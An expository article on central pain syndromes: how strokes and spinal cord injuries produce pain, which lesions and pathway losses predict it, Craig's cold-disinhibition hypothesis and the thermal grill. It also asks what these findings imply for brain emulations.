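# Central Pain Syndromes: How Faults in the Nervous System Produce Pain, and What This Implies for Brain Emulations

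## How pain normally arises, and what central pain is

Central pain results from a lesion or disease of the brain or spinal cord, somewhere along the pathways for body sensation. The person feels it elsewhere, such as in a hand, a leg or one side of the face. The most common causes are stroke, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury, according to *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting*. *Neurosurgical Treatment of Pain* recounts that the French neurologist Jules Dejerine defined a painful syndrome of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, in 1906, and that the term "central pain" first appeared in 1914.

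*The IASP classification of chronic pain for ICD-11* (Scholz, Finnerup and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical case. (IASP is the International Association for the Study of Pain, the field's main scientific society, and ICD-11 is the World Health Organization's current catalogue of diseases.) A 40-year-old man injured his spinal cord at chest level five years ago, though some of its function survived. He now has burning, squeezing pain in both legs, at about 6 on a scale of 10, and light touch sometimes hurts them. The pain built up over the first six months after the injury. He has trouble detecting touch and temperature in the painful area. Damage to a sensory pathway often leaves a person numb, but sometimes it leaves them both numb and in pain, a combination that Scholz and colleagues call paradoxical.

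### From a burn to a feeling of pain

When someone touches a hot pan, the heat activates nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to actual or threatened damage with electrical signals. Those signals travel to the spinal cord mainly along two kinds of nerve fibre. *The Role of the Thalamus in Nociception* reports that thinly insulated Aδ fibres carry signals at 20 to 30 metres per second, and uninsulated C fibres at 0.5 to 2 metres per second. Over a metre of nerve, the Aδ signal arrives within about a twentieth of a second, while the C signal takes between half a second and two seconds. This delay fits the common experience of a sharp sting followed by a slower, burning ache.

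Both kinds of fibre end in the dorsal horn, the part of the cord where pain and touch fibres make their first connections. A network of short neurons there excites or inhibits the cells that project to the brain, and the cord's output depends on the balance between excitation and inhibition. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) lists several ways in which inflammation or nerve injury can upset that balance. Inhibition may weaken, synapses may strengthen, or touch signals may enter the pain pathway, which is normally separate. The same burn then produces more output than before, or a light touch produces output that normally only a burn would.

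The spinothalamic tract, the main pathway for pain and temperature, runs from the dorsal horn across to the other side of the cord and up to the thalamus. Because of this crossing, pain caused by a stroke in the right half of the brain is usually felt on the left side of the body. The thalamus filters and combines signals as well as relaying them. In the classical account, three streams run from the thalamus to the cortex. The lateral stream runs to the somatosensory cortex and deals with where the burn is and what it feels like. The medial stream runs to the cingulate cortex, on the inner face of each hemisphere, and deals with how unpleasant and urgent the burn is. The posterior stream carries information about intensity to the back of the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain.

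van Strien and Hollmann consider this too neat: the streams interconnect heavily, and people often go on feeling pain after large lesions to them. The anatomy is also lopsided. In primates most of the traffic goes to the posterior insula, the neighbouring parietal operculum and the middle of the cingulate cortex, with fewer fibres reaching the primary somatosensory cortex, as Bastuji, Frot and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of sensory and limbic noxious input into the anterior insula*, point out.

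*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that the earliest cortical response to a painful laser pulse comes after 180 to 230 milliseconds, in the posterior insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex. Bastuji and colleagues used five-millisecond heat pulses to trace the next second of activity in ten people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes deep in the brain for surgical planning. The posterior insula and the amygdala, which is central to fear and other emotions, began to respond almost simultaneously, and the anterior (front) insula followed about 30 milliseconds later. The amygdala gets its signal by a separate route, through the parabrachial complex in the brainstem. So the sensory and emotional processing of a burn start in parallel. They appear to come together in the anterior insula within a second, but the evidence for this is correlated rhythms,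 which Bastuji and colleagues acknowledge do not establish cause. The evidence for the parallel start is firmer. This matters clinically because an injury can cut one route and leave the other working.

Of these areas, the posterior insula has the strongest evidence for a special role in pain. When surgeons stimulate it electrically in conscious patients, some of them feel burning, stinging or cramping. *The Perception and Endogenous Modulation of Pain* reports that stimulating the primary somatosensory cortex causes tingling and feelings of temperature change, but no pain. However, *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula Are Not Specific* found that stimuli that aren't painful can evoke the same electrical responses in the insula as painful ones. Van Strien and Hollmann conclude that the brain has no dedicated pain network. In their view, pain arises from shifting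 activity across many regions that all have other functions too, and an observer could not tell whether someone is in pain from the activity of any single site.

The brain also sends signals down to the spinal cord. The periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, acts on a region lower in the brainstem called the rostral ventromedial medulla, which in turn acts on the dorsal horn. Some cells in this region, called ON cells, strengthen the pain signal in the dorsal horn, and others, called OFF cells, weaken it. The locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline, can reduce acute pain but may add to chronic pain. Through pathways like these, severe stress or belief in a dummy pill can make a burn hurt less, and opioid drugs produce much of their effect. Because of these pathways, pain could also increase without any extra signal from the skin. If an injury removes something that normally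 restrains a circuit, the circuit becomes more active, which neurologists call disinhibition.

### Why pain and nociception are different things

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and signalling of harm, while pain is what the person feels. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) deliberately distinguishes the two. Its current definition, from 2020, describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". A note to the definition adds that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons.

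Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. Nociception makes a sitting person shift position, triggers the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot pan, and raises blood pressure, but the person may feel no pain. Van Strien and Hollmann give phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb they no longer have, as an example of pain without nociception.

The important word in the definition for central pain is "resembling". The man with the cord injury has an experience like that of someone with burned legs, and IASP counts it as pain whether or not anything has burned his legs. The 1979 definition covered such cases by including pain that people describe in terms of damage. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* explains that critics objected to this wording because infants and patients with dementia obviously have pain but cannot describe it. The 2020 notes therefore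 state that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in humans or other animals.

Cohen, Weisman and Quintner reject this separation in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, arguing that nociception is necessary for pain, though not sufficient. In their view, the word "resembling" in IASP's definition leaves clinicians no way to say that a reported experience is not pain. They also cite a review that found no convincing demonstration of pain without nociception. But they want to widen "nociception" from the encoding of a harmful stimulus to any activation of a "nociceptive apparatus" that includes parts of the immune system, so much of the dispute depends on what the word means. Suppose a thalamus has lost its normal input in a stroke and now fires on its own, and the patient feels pain in an unharmed hand. No harmful stimulus has touched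 the hand, so there is no nociception in IASP's sense, but there may be in the wider sense.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Central post-stroke pain is central pain that follows a stroke anywhere along the pathways for body sensation, whether from a blocked or a bleeding vessel. Thalamic pain, or Dejerine-Roussy syndrome, is the form in which the lesion lies in the thalamus, but many cases of central post-stroke pain involve lesions elsewhere. Mohanan, Nithya and colleagues (2023) report in *Stroke-Induced Central Pain* that the broader term replaced the older "thalamic pain" once physicians recognised that strokes outside the thalamus could cause similar pain.

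To diagnose central pain after spinal cord injury, Scholz and colleagues require that the patient feel the pain at or below the level of the injury, in an area where sensation is disturbed. The cause of pain close to the injury can be hard to determine, because the accident may also have damaged nerve roots, which belong to the peripheral nervous system. This problem mostly disappears further down. *Guidelines for chronic pain in adult spinal cord injury population* gives the usual dividing line, defining central pain as pain more than three levels below the injury, which researchers call below-level pain.

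Central sensitization is a mechanism in which pain-signalling neurons in the spinal cord or brain respond more strongly than they used to, or start responding to input that was previously too weak to affect them. IASP's *Pain Terms* (2011) restricts the term "sensitization" to cases where both the input to the neurons and their output are known. Experimenters can measure both in animals, but clinicians usually have to infer sensitization from a patient's symptoms. It may develop alongside a stroke or spinal cord injury, or in a nervous system with no lesion.

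The 2011 list still has a loose entry for "central pain" that covers dysfunction of the central nervous system as well as lesions, so pain from sensitization alone would qualify. ICD-11 requires a lesion or disease for chronic central neuropathic pain, which distinguishes the syndromes from the mechanism of sensitization.

The names of pain symptoms do not indicate their cause. Spontaneous pain occurs without any stimulus to the painful region. Allodynia is pain from something that does not normally hurt, such as a sleeve brushing the arm or a cool breeze. Hyperalgesia is greater than normal pain from something that does normally hurt, such as a pinprick. All three can occur in central post-stroke pain and after spinal cord injury. Clinicians also treat allodynia and hyperalgesia as the usual signs of sensitization, so the same symptom may have quite different causes in two patients.

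In central pain, the damaged tissue is in the brain or spinal cord. A patient's foot can burn even though nothing wrong in the foot would explain it. People sometimes describe central pain as pain without injured tissue, but this is true only of the part that hurts. The exception is sensitization without a lesion, in which there may be no demonstrable damage anywhere.

Two related categories are distinct from these. Peripheral neuropathic pain comes from a lesion or disease of the sensory nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, as when diabetes damages the nerves of the feet. Nociplastic pain, which includes fibromyalgia, arises from altered nociception without clear evidence of either tissue damage that activates nociceptors or a lesion of the sensory nervous system. In *What is nociplastic pain?*, Cohen (2021) rightly argues that "nociplastic pain" and "central sensitization" are not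 synonyms and that neither is a diagnosis, though Mohanan and colleagues treat the first as a new name for the second.

### Emulations, and the question they raise

Whole-brain emulation is software meant to reproduce a particular brain's function by copying its structure and the behaviour of its parts. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, whereas an emulation must produce them through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, its answer would probably be false. They count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. A partial emulation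 covers less, perhaps one brain area or several interacting ones, so in principle someone could emulate little more than the thalamus and the insula. Nobody has done this for a human being. By 2025 researchers had models of the fruit fly's whole brain that predicted some of its neural responses, but in the largest piece of human cortex mapped down to its synapses, about a cubic millimetre, they had fully checked only 104 of some 16,000 cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new recordings, amid doubts that it can work. A model that merely fitted those recordings would still be a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

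Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who has also worked as a computational neuroscientist, warned in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans might lead to brain-damaged emulations. Studying people can partly answer whether such damage could hurt, because some people have faults in the brain or spinal cord that cause pain, while others have faults that do not. The questions are which faults in a nervous system are enough to cause pain, under what conditions, and whether the same faults would matter in an emulation.

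*Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting* treats a lesion as necessary but not sufficient for central neuropathic pain, since only some people with damage to the spinothalamic pathway develop it. For example, two people can have strokes that damage this pathway, and only one of them may develop pain.

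## Which strokes cause pain, and which do not

Neurologists have been trying to explain the difference between those two people since 1906, when Dejerine and his colleague Gustave Roussy described the thalamic syndrome. Their patients had lost much of the feeling on one side of the body after damage to the thalamus on the opposite side, and the numb side hurt severely and persistently. But damage to the thalamus can't be the whole explanation, since strokes elsewhere can cause similar pain and most strokes in the thalamus cause none.

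### Numb skin that burns

Stroke survivors can have pain for many reasons. A weak arm can pull on the shoulder, stiff muscles can cramp, and some people already had bad knees or headaches before the stroke. To find out what distinguishes central pain, Barbosa, da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting central post-stroke pain*, compared 39 patients who definitely had it with 32 stroke patients who had developed muscle, joint or headache pain since their stroke and 31 who had no chronic pain.

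Of the patients with central pain, 82 per cent described burning, 67 per cent tingling, and 64 per cent pain brought on by cold. Their pain was mostly in the face, arms and legs, and for four in five it was continuous. The patients with ordinary pain felt it mainly in the neck, shoulders and knees, usually on and off, and none mentioned tingling or electric shocks. Stroking the skin with cotton wool hurt 24 of the 39 patients with central pain, and touching it with a metal rod at room temperature also hurt 24. Among the 63 other patients, the cotton wool hurt two and the rod hurt one.

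Barbosa and colleagues also cooled or warmed a patch of skin until the patient noticed the change. In patients with central pain, the skin that burned, and that often hurt when something cool touched it, was worse at detecting temperature. The median patient noticed cooling at 29.2 °C on the healthy side, but on the painful side the temperature had to fall to 18.8 °C. They noticed warmth at 34.9 °C on the healthy side and 42.8 °C on the painful side, where heat also had to be hotter before it hurt. In patients without pain, the two sides differed by only a degree or two.

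Barbosa and colleagues counted cold sensation as lost only if the threshold on the affected side was below 41 per cent of the threshold on the other side. Someone whose healthy side notices cooling at 29.2 °C would meet this criterion only if the affected side felt no cold until about 12 °C. The odds of having central pain, rather than ordinary pain or none, were 12 times as high in patients with this loss as in patients without it (95 per cent confidence interval 3.8 to 41.6). This doesn't mean the risk was 12 times as high, because the researchers had decided how many patients of each kind to recruit.

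A quick bedside test alone would have missed the difference. When the examiners touched the skin with a metal rod, they found reduced cold sensation in 62 per cent of patients with central pain, 59 per cent of those with ordinary pain and 42 per cent of those with no pain, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Many strokes probably dull the sense of temperature a little, with central pain accompanying the more severe losses.

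*Pathological features of post-stroke pain* (Igawa, Osumi and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, supports the same conclusion. The researchers pressed a probe at 8 °C against the skin of 24 patients with central pain, 26 with other pain after a stroke and 20 with no pain. Central pain was associated with feeling the cold less than on the healthy side (odds ratio 19.6) and with feeling more pain from it (odds ratio 13.6). The confidence intervals are very wide, from 2.7 to 142 for the first and from 1.1 to 163 for the second, so the study supports the direction of these links but leaves their size very uncertain.

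This evidence is somewhat circular. Doctors diagnose central pain partly by finding disturbed sensation in the painful area, so a study of diagnosed patients is bound to find the two together. But any kind of sensory disturbance meets the diagnostic rules, so the prominence of lost cold sensation is a real finding.

The pain often starts late. *The Management of Poststroke Thalamic Pain* reports that up to 40 per cent of cases begin within a month of the stroke, over 40 per cent between one month and a year, and a few between one and six years. A stroke kills tissue within hours or days, so if the pain takes months to appear, something in the surviving nervous system has probably kept changing.

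### How common it is

Mohanan and colleagues give a range of 1 to 35 per cent for the share of stroke patients who develop central pain. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and whom they examined.

Some high figures don't measure how common central pain is after a stroke. Mohanan and colleagues also quote a prevalence of 38.2 per cent from the study by Barbosa and colleagues, but this is the proportion of patients with central pain (39 of 102) in a sample that the researchers assembled for comparison. Other figures include every kind of pain. Stegemann, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroimaging Correlates of Post‐Stroke Pain After Ischemic Stroke*, followed 1,022 people after minor strokes and found that 47 per cent reported pain a year later. However, 43 per cent had already reported pain within two weeks of the stroke, and much of it was presumably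 the everyday pain of people in their sixties. *Pain Following Stroke* points out that writers often treat "post-stroke pain" and "central post-stroke pain" as the same thing.

Stricter definitions give lower figures that vary less. *Opioids in Post-stroke Pain* cites a population-based study in which 3.5 per cent of patients definitely had central pain. The figure rose to 5.8 per cent with probable cases included, and to 6.7 per cent with the further addition of anyone who had similar pain or unpleasant sensations. Mohanan and colleagues report a figure of 5.9 per cent from a Helsinki register of 824 people who had strokes before the age of 50. Hospital samples tend to give higher figures. In *Prevalence and Clinical Patterns of Central Post-stroke Pain Syndrome*, Gulati, Sara and colleagues (2026) diagnosed central pain in 100 of 720 patients, or 13.9 per cent. A fair estimate is roughly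 3 to 12 per cent of all stroke patients, and the population-based figures point to the lower half of that range.

The risk of central pain is much higher when a stroke has affected the sense of touch, pain or temperature. *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting* gives 7.3 per cent for all survivors and 18 per cent for those with sensory deficits. These figures are compatible if about 41 per cent of survivors have such deficits and almost all central pain occurs among them, since 18 per cent of 41 per cent is about 7.4 per cent.

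Estimates of how often thalamic strokes cause central pain also disagree. *Somatosensory Profile of Central Post Stroke Pain of Thalamic Origin* gives 25 to 33 per cent, while Sprenger, Seifert and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the risk of central post-stroke pain of thalamic origin*, give about 7 per cent. Both cite early work by the neurologists Julien Bogousslavsky and Grethe Andersen, so the difference most likely comes from which strokes they count. Many thalamic strokes hit nuclei that deal with alertness, memory or movement, and including them lowers the estimate. For strokes in the thalamus's main sensory relay, *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting* gives up to 25 per cent. In a small 2002 prevention trial cited by Sprenger and colleagues, seven of 39 people with damage to this relay (18 per cent) developed pain. About a quarter is therefore a reasonable, perhaps slightly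 high, estimate for thalamic strokes that cause sensory loss, which means that most people even in this high-risk group do not develop central pain.

### A small spot in the thalamus

The thalamus consists of many clusters of neurons, or nuclei, and a stroke there usually damages several at once. The ventral posterior nucleus is the main relay for sensation from the body. The pulvinar, a much larger nucleus behind it, is better known for its role in vision and attention.

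Sprenger and colleagues compared 10 patients who had thalamic pain with 10 who were still free of it at least two years after a thalamic stroke. They outlined each lesion on an MRI scan, flipped the left-sided ones so that all the lesions lay on the right, and warped every brain to fit a common template. This let them count how many lesions from each group covered each cubic millimetre of the thalamus.

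Nine of the 10 painful lesions overlapped at the border between the ventral posterior nucleus and the pulvinar, in a spot of about 3 cubic millimetres. None of the painless lesions reached it. Sprenger and colleagues report an odds ratio of 81 for damage at this spot, a strikingly large number that deserves a closer look. The formula is:

odds ratio = (in pain and damaged × pain-free and undamaged) ÷ (in pain and undamaged × pain-free and damaged)

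With the real counts, the ratio is (9 × 10) ÷ (1 × 0), which is undefined because it divides by zero. Sprenger and colleagues replaced the zero with a one, as if one of the pain-free patients had damage at the spot. That leaves nine pain-free patients without damage there, and the ratio becomes (9 × 9) ÷ (1 × 1) = 81.

They call the substitution conservative, which is right in that the actual counts would give an infinite ratio. But it also makes the figure of 81 depend on the size of the study. If the lesion of one more patient in pain had missed the spot, the ratio would have been (8 × 9) ÷ (2 × 1) = 36. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent confidence interval around 81 gives a range of about 4 to 1,500. Even this range is too high, because the researchers chose the spot for having the highest ratio on the map, and the highest of many noisy values usually overstates the true one.

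Sprenger and colleagues also acknowledge a bias. The lesions that caused pain were much larger than those that did not, with a median volume of 954 cubic millimetres versus 206, so they were more likely to cover any given spot. They still believe that location matters more than size, partly because one of their patients had a small lesion and unmistakable thalamic pain.

A simpler comparison in the same data is more persuasive. The ventral posterior nucleus, the thalamus's main sensory relay, was damaged in nine of the 10 patients with pain and in eight of the 10 without it, most of whom had other sensory symptoms. Damage to this nucleus therefore hardly distinguished the groups, whereas damage at its back edge did. Sprenger and colleagues also cite 1993 experiments by the neurosurgeon Frederick Lenz, in which electrically stimulating patients' thalamus near this back edge was more likely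 to cause pain than stimulating the core of the nucleus.

Researchers still dispute which cells at the border matter. The neuroanatomist Bud Craig thinks that thalamic pain comes from the loss of a temperature pathway that normally restrains pain, and he placed the relay for that pathway in a small neighbouring nucleus. Standard atlases don't include this nucleus, so Sprenger and colleagues could not check whether the lesions had damaged it.

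### Testing the pathway as well as the place

An MRI scan shows where tissue has died, but it doesn't directly show whether pain signals still get through. Vartiainen, Perchet and colleagues (2016), in *Thalamic pain*, therefore tested the pathways as well as mapping the lesions. Of their 42 patients with thalamic strokes, 31 had developed pain and 11 had not. They tested the pain and temperature pathway by measuring sensory thresholds and recording the brain's electrical response to brief laser pulses that heat the skin. They tested the touch pathway, which also carries vibration and the sense of where a limb is, by recording the brain's response to painless stimulation and giving patients tasks such as recognising an object by feel.

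The painful lesions overlapped most in the front of the pulvinar, a major target of the spinothalamic tract and close to Sprenger's spot, while the painless ones overlapped most in the ventral posterior nucleus. Faults in the pain and temperature pathway were associated with pain, but faults in the touch pathway were about equally common in patients with and without pain, so losing the sense of touch did not seem to add to the risk of pain.

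Vartiainen and colleagues then combined pathway damage and pulvinar damage in a statistical model to identify the patients with pain. The model flagged 93 per cent of the patients in pain (its sensitivity), and 87 per cent of the patients it flagged were in pain (its positive predictive value). Positive predictive value depends on how common pain is in the sample, so the 87 per cent figure is not the chance that a new stroke patient whom the model flags will develop pain. In this sample, 31 of 42 patients had pain, so flagging everyone would have given a predictive value of 74 per cent.

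A fairer test of the model would be a population in which a quarter of patients develop pain. Its sensitivity implies that it flagged about 29 of the 31 patients in pain. Roughly 87 per cent of the patients it flagged were in pain, so it must also have flagged about four of the 11 without pain. It therefore cleared about seven of the 11, a specificity of 64 per cent.

In a group of 100 new patients with thalamic strokes and sensory loss, of whom 25 will develop pain, the model would correctly flag about 23 of the 25. It would also wrongly flag 27 of the other 75 (36 per cent). Of the 50 people flagged, 23 would develop pain, so the predictive value falls to about 46 per cent. That is still nearly double the 25 per cent risk they started with. The model is more useful for reassurance, because only about two of the 50 people it does not flag would develop pain.

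Even these figures are rough, because the specificity is based on 11 people. It could plausibly be from about 31 to 89 per cent, which would put the predictive value between about 31 and 74 per cent. Models also tend to predict more accurately for the patients used to build them than for new ones.

### From the brainstem to the cortex

Strokes elsewhere along the pain and temperature pathway also cause pain, as we would expect if damage to that pathway is what matters. *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting* reports that central pain is frequent after strokes in the side of the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. These strokes can cause pain in the face on the same side as the lesion and in the body on the opposite side, because at that level the pain fibres from the body have already crossed over, while those from the face have not.

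In *Operculo-insular pain (parasylvian pain)*, Garcia-Larrea, Perchet and colleagues (2010) examined strokes at the other end of the pathway, in the cortex. Among 270 patients with disturbed bodily sensation, they found five who had central pain and an isolated loss of pain and temperature sensation after a cortical stroke. All five had damage to the posterior insula and the neighbouring inner part of the parietal operculum, where most spinothalamic input to the cortex arrives. They could still recognise objects by feel and sense the position of their limbs, and their brains responded normally to painless stimulation. But their sense of heat, cold and pain was badly impaired, and their brain responses to painful laser pulses were abnormal.

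These five cases separate the two pathways more cleanly than most thalamic strokes can. The pathways run so close together in the thalamus that a stroke there usually damages both, but they spread out in the cortex. The five patients had damage to the pain and temperature pathway and severe pain, while their sense of touch was intact. The cases can't show how often such damage causes pain, because the researchers picked patients who had this combination of symptoms. Destroying part of the posterior insula can apparently cause pain, as can stimulating it electrically in experiments.

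In the largest lesion study, *Neuroanatomy and lesion networks of central poststroke pain*, Karoam, Bruss and colleagues (2025) tested the whole pain pathway. Before looking at the lesions, they drew its expected route from the brainstem to the cortex, including the bundles of fibres between the relays. They then compared 72 patients who had central pain with 123 stroke patients who had no pain, using one part of the sample to look for differences and the other to check them. Painful lesions overlapped the pathway more than painless ones did. When the researchers searched the data for the region most strongly associated with pain, they found the lower back part of the thalamus and the fibres next to it, mostly inside the pathway they had drawn. Sprenger's study had found much the same region, but without a hypothesis fixed in advance or a check in separate patients.

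Elias, De Vloo and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Mapping the network underpinnings of central poststroke pain and analgesic neuromodulation* (2020). They compared the lesions of 17 patients with 220 other lesions and found the highest odds ratio, 63, along the sensory pathways that ascend to the cortex. All 17 patients had received electrical brain stimulation for their pain, so they represent the severe end of the condition.

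Stegemann and colleagues found a very different result in patients with minor strokes. Of 391 patients with usable scans, 18 had developed new severe pain of any kind after a year. Anxiety at the start predicted this pain, with an odds ratio of 2.9, but no lesion site did. With only 18 cases, the study could easily have missed a real effect of location. But the contrast also makes sense if most of these patients had sore shoulders or stiff joints, which don't require damage to the pain pathway.

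### Looking for a shared network

Lesions that cause the same symptom can lie far apart, so some researchers have asked whether they disturb the same network. They use a method called lesion network mapping, which starts with the location of a patient's lesion. Using brain scans of about 1,000 healthy people, they find the regions where activity normally rises and falls together with activity at that location. The lesion may have disrupted those regions in the patient's brain.

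Elias and colleagues found that most of the painful lesions in their sample had such connections with the cingulate cortex, the insula, the thalamus and part of the parietal lobe. The thalamus and the posterior insula were also connected to the sites where electrical stimulation had relieved pain. Kim, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Network Effects of Brain Lesions Causing Central Poststroke Pain*, got closely matching maps from two independent sets of lesions, with a correlation of 0.82. In the patients whose brain metabolism they could measure, it tended to be abnormal in the mapped regions. They then aimed magnetic stimulation at the network in seven patients, and six improved. This is encouraging, but seven patients are too few to rule out a placebo response. Karoam and colleagues also found a link to parts of the motor cortex that help coordinate whole-body movements.

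It is hard to tell how much of this is specific to central pain. When Stegemann and colleagues applied the same method to their 18 patients with severe pain of all kinds, they also found a network that included the cingulate cortex, the insula and the thalamus, which are involved in pain generally and in emotion and attention. Similar maps for such different kinds of pain suggest that the method picks up something broader than the cause of central pain. The scans of healthy people also can't show how a particular patient's brain has reorganised since the stroke. The network studies make it plausible that a small lesion has distant effects, but the evidence on where a lesion has to be to cause pain comes mainly from the lesions themselves and from sensory tests.

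### Why pathway damage is not enough

Damage to the two pathways also has different effects outside the brain. Garcia-Larrea (2014), in *The Pathophysiology of Neuropathic Pain*, writes that diseases that destroy only the thick nerve fibres for touch and position, such as Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, do not commonly cause pain, even when they remove almost all the sensation those fibres provide. Diseases that affect the thin fibres for pain and temperature, such as diabetes, very often do. He concludes that damage to the pain pathways is necessary for neuropathic pain, "or at least widely prevalent".

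That caution seems right, and "close to necessary" describes the evidence better than "necessary". In Barbosa and colleagues' sample, 15 of the 39 patients with central pain felt the cold rod normally. They may have had damage that only a finer test would detect, or damage of another kind.

It is much clearer that the damage alone is not enough to cause pain. Of the 31 patients without pain in the same study, 13 had reduced cold sensation in the bedside test.

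One possible reason is that the damage differs in ways a sensory examination can't detect. Garcia-Larrea notes that pain is common when the spinothalamic tract has been crushed or starved of blood, but much rarer when a surgeon has cut it cleanly. A stroke or crush injury leaves much more dying, inflamed and half-working tissue around its edges than a clean cut does. Heredity may also play a part. Garcia-Larrea cites experiments in which strains of mice given the same injury differed in how readily they developed signs of pain. Sprenger and colleagues found that age, sex and the side of the lesion had been inconsistent predictors in earlier studies, although *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting* reports more pain after strokes in the right thalamus.

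Whether a stroke causes pain may depend on which pathways survive as well as which are destroyed. Garcia-Larrea reports that, in patients with strokes in the side of the medulla, researchers have linked pain to the survival of a tract that carries signals from the face to the thalamus on the damaged side. Barbosa and colleagues found that central pain went with a lopsided loss of temperature sense. They compared the detection of cold and warmth on the two sides of the body, using a ratio that equals 1 when the painful side is no different from the healthy one. The median was 0.95 in patients with ordinary pain and 0.91 in those with none, but 0.57 in those with central pain. They also cite studies that found a similar link in other conditions. In syringomyelia, in which a fluid-filled cavity forms inside the spinal cord, the difference between the two sides of the body was the only measure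 that separated patients with pain from those without. After strokes in the medulla, pain was less common when the loss was similar on both sides.

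## How losing one pathway can release pain in another

A stroke can leave a patient with burning pain in a numb hand. Lost brain tissue readily explains numbness and weakness, but the pain is harder to explain because it is a new sensation.

The nineteenth-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson reasoned that dead tissue can't produce a new symptom, so any symptom the patient gains must come from tissue that survives. He concluded that a lesion can add a symptom only by releasing a part of the nervous system that the dead part used to restrain. For example, stiffness often follows a stroke because the stroke cuts off signals that normally keep reflexes in check. An arm that the patient can barely move also becomes tight, with brisk reflexes.

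In 1911 the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes applied this principle to thalamic pain. *A New Version of the Thalamic Disinhibition Hypothesis of Central Pain* (Craig, 1998) sets out their reasoning. Their patients were bad at judging pain and temperature, so the damaged area, towards the outside and back of the thalamus, presumably handled those judgements. But the patients still felt the unpleasantness of pain, often to an exaggerated degree, so this feeling presumably arose in the undamaged medial thalamus, nearer the midline. Head and Holmes concluded that the lateral (outer) thalamus normally inhibits the medial thalamus, and that the stroke had removed this inhibition. A later survey of thalamic strokes supported their conclusion about the location of the damage. Lesions caused central pain only if they included the outer back part of the thalamus, and never if they were confined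 to the medial thalamus.

Their account had two gaps. First, few fibres run directly from the lateral to the medial thalamus. Second, they seem to have believed that the medial thalamus received all its inhibition and excitation from the lateral thalamus. If so, a lesion of the lateral thalamus should remove both and leave the medial thalamus quiet. An explanation of pain as a release also needs to include what still excites the released circuit.

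### Craig's hypothesis

Craig proposed that the missing restraint is the sensation of cold. His hypothesis depends on two kinds of cell that send signals up the spinothalamic tract from lamina I, the outermost layer of the dorsal horn.

Cooling-specific cells, which get their input from Aδ fibres, start to respond when the skin cools below its normal temperature of about 34 °C. Polymodal nociceptive cells, which get their input from C fibres, respond to harmful heat, pinching and cold. They begin responding to cold at about 24 °C, a comfortable room temperature. At a skin temperature of 20 °C, both kinds of cell are active, but the cooling-specific cells are more active. Below about 15 °C, the polymodal cells are more active, and the person feels the burning pain of extreme cold.

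So some pain-signalling cells are already active at temperatures that feel merely cool. Craig proposes that this doesn't hurt because the cooling signal inhibits the polymodal signal somewhere in the brain. In his scheme, the cooling signal takes a lateral route through a small nucleus at the back of the thalamus, called VMpo, to the insula. The polymodal signal takes a medial route through a different nucleus, MDvc, to the anterior cingulate cortex, which he associates with the unpleasantness of pain.

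A stroke anywhere along the lateral route would then remove both the cooling signal and the inhibition it produces, while the medial route would still receive its own input from the spinal cord. This fills the second gap in Head and Holmes's account, because the excitation and the inhibition arrive separately and a lesion can remove one without the other. Craig was less sure how the lateral route inhibits the medial one. He considered connections between the insula and the cingulate cortex, signals from the insula down to the brainstem, and a direct cooling input to MDvc, and he suspected that the inhibition happens at several levels.

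He also suggested why mammals might have this arrangement. Cool skin is often harmless and sometimes pleasant, but severe cold is dangerous. If the cooling signal cancels the burning signal until the cold becomes severe, the animal feels a sharp difference between harmless and dangerous cold, and has a strong motive to seek warmth when it needs to.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from people with healthy brains. Experimenters can press on a nerve so that its A fibres stop conducting while its C fibres keep working. The volunteer can then no longer feel cold in that patch of skin, but a cold object causes burning pain there at temperatures as high as 24 °C, instead of the usual threshold of about 15 °C. The new threshold is close to the temperature at which the polymodal cells begin to respond to cold. The pressure makes a harmless stimulus painful by removing a signal, without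 adding a pain signal of its own.

But the A fibres also include touch fibres, so the block alone can't show that the cold fibres do the inhibiting. To show that, researchers have to change the cooling signal without blocking the nerve.

### The thermal grill

In the 1890s, the Swedish physiologist Torsten Thunberg devised the thermal grill, a row of alternating cool (20 °C) and warm (40 °C) bars. Neither temperature hurts on its own. When people lay a hand across both, they tend to feel less cold than they would from the cool bars alone, but they also feel a burning, icy sensation that many of them call painful.

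Craig and Catherine Bushnell recorded from lamina I cells in cats to find out why. The warm bars halved the activity of the cooling-specific cells but did not change the polymodal cells' response to the cool bars. The balance of activity therefore shifted towards the polymodal cells, as it does in dangerous cold.

Craig turned this into a simple model, in which pain depends on the average firing of the polymodal cells minus that of the cooling-specific cells. With the recorded firing rates, the model predicted that the grill would hurt about as much as a uniform surface at 10 °C, and the volunteers' average pain ratings matched. The numbers in the following table are invented to show how the subtraction works. A result of zero or less means no pain.

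| Situation | Polymodal signal | Cooling signal reaching the brain | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool skin, healthy brain | 6 | 10 | −4 | No pain |
| Thermal grill, healthy brain | 6 | 5 | 1 | Mild burning |
| Cool skin, lateral route destroyed | 6 | 0 | 6 | Strong burning |
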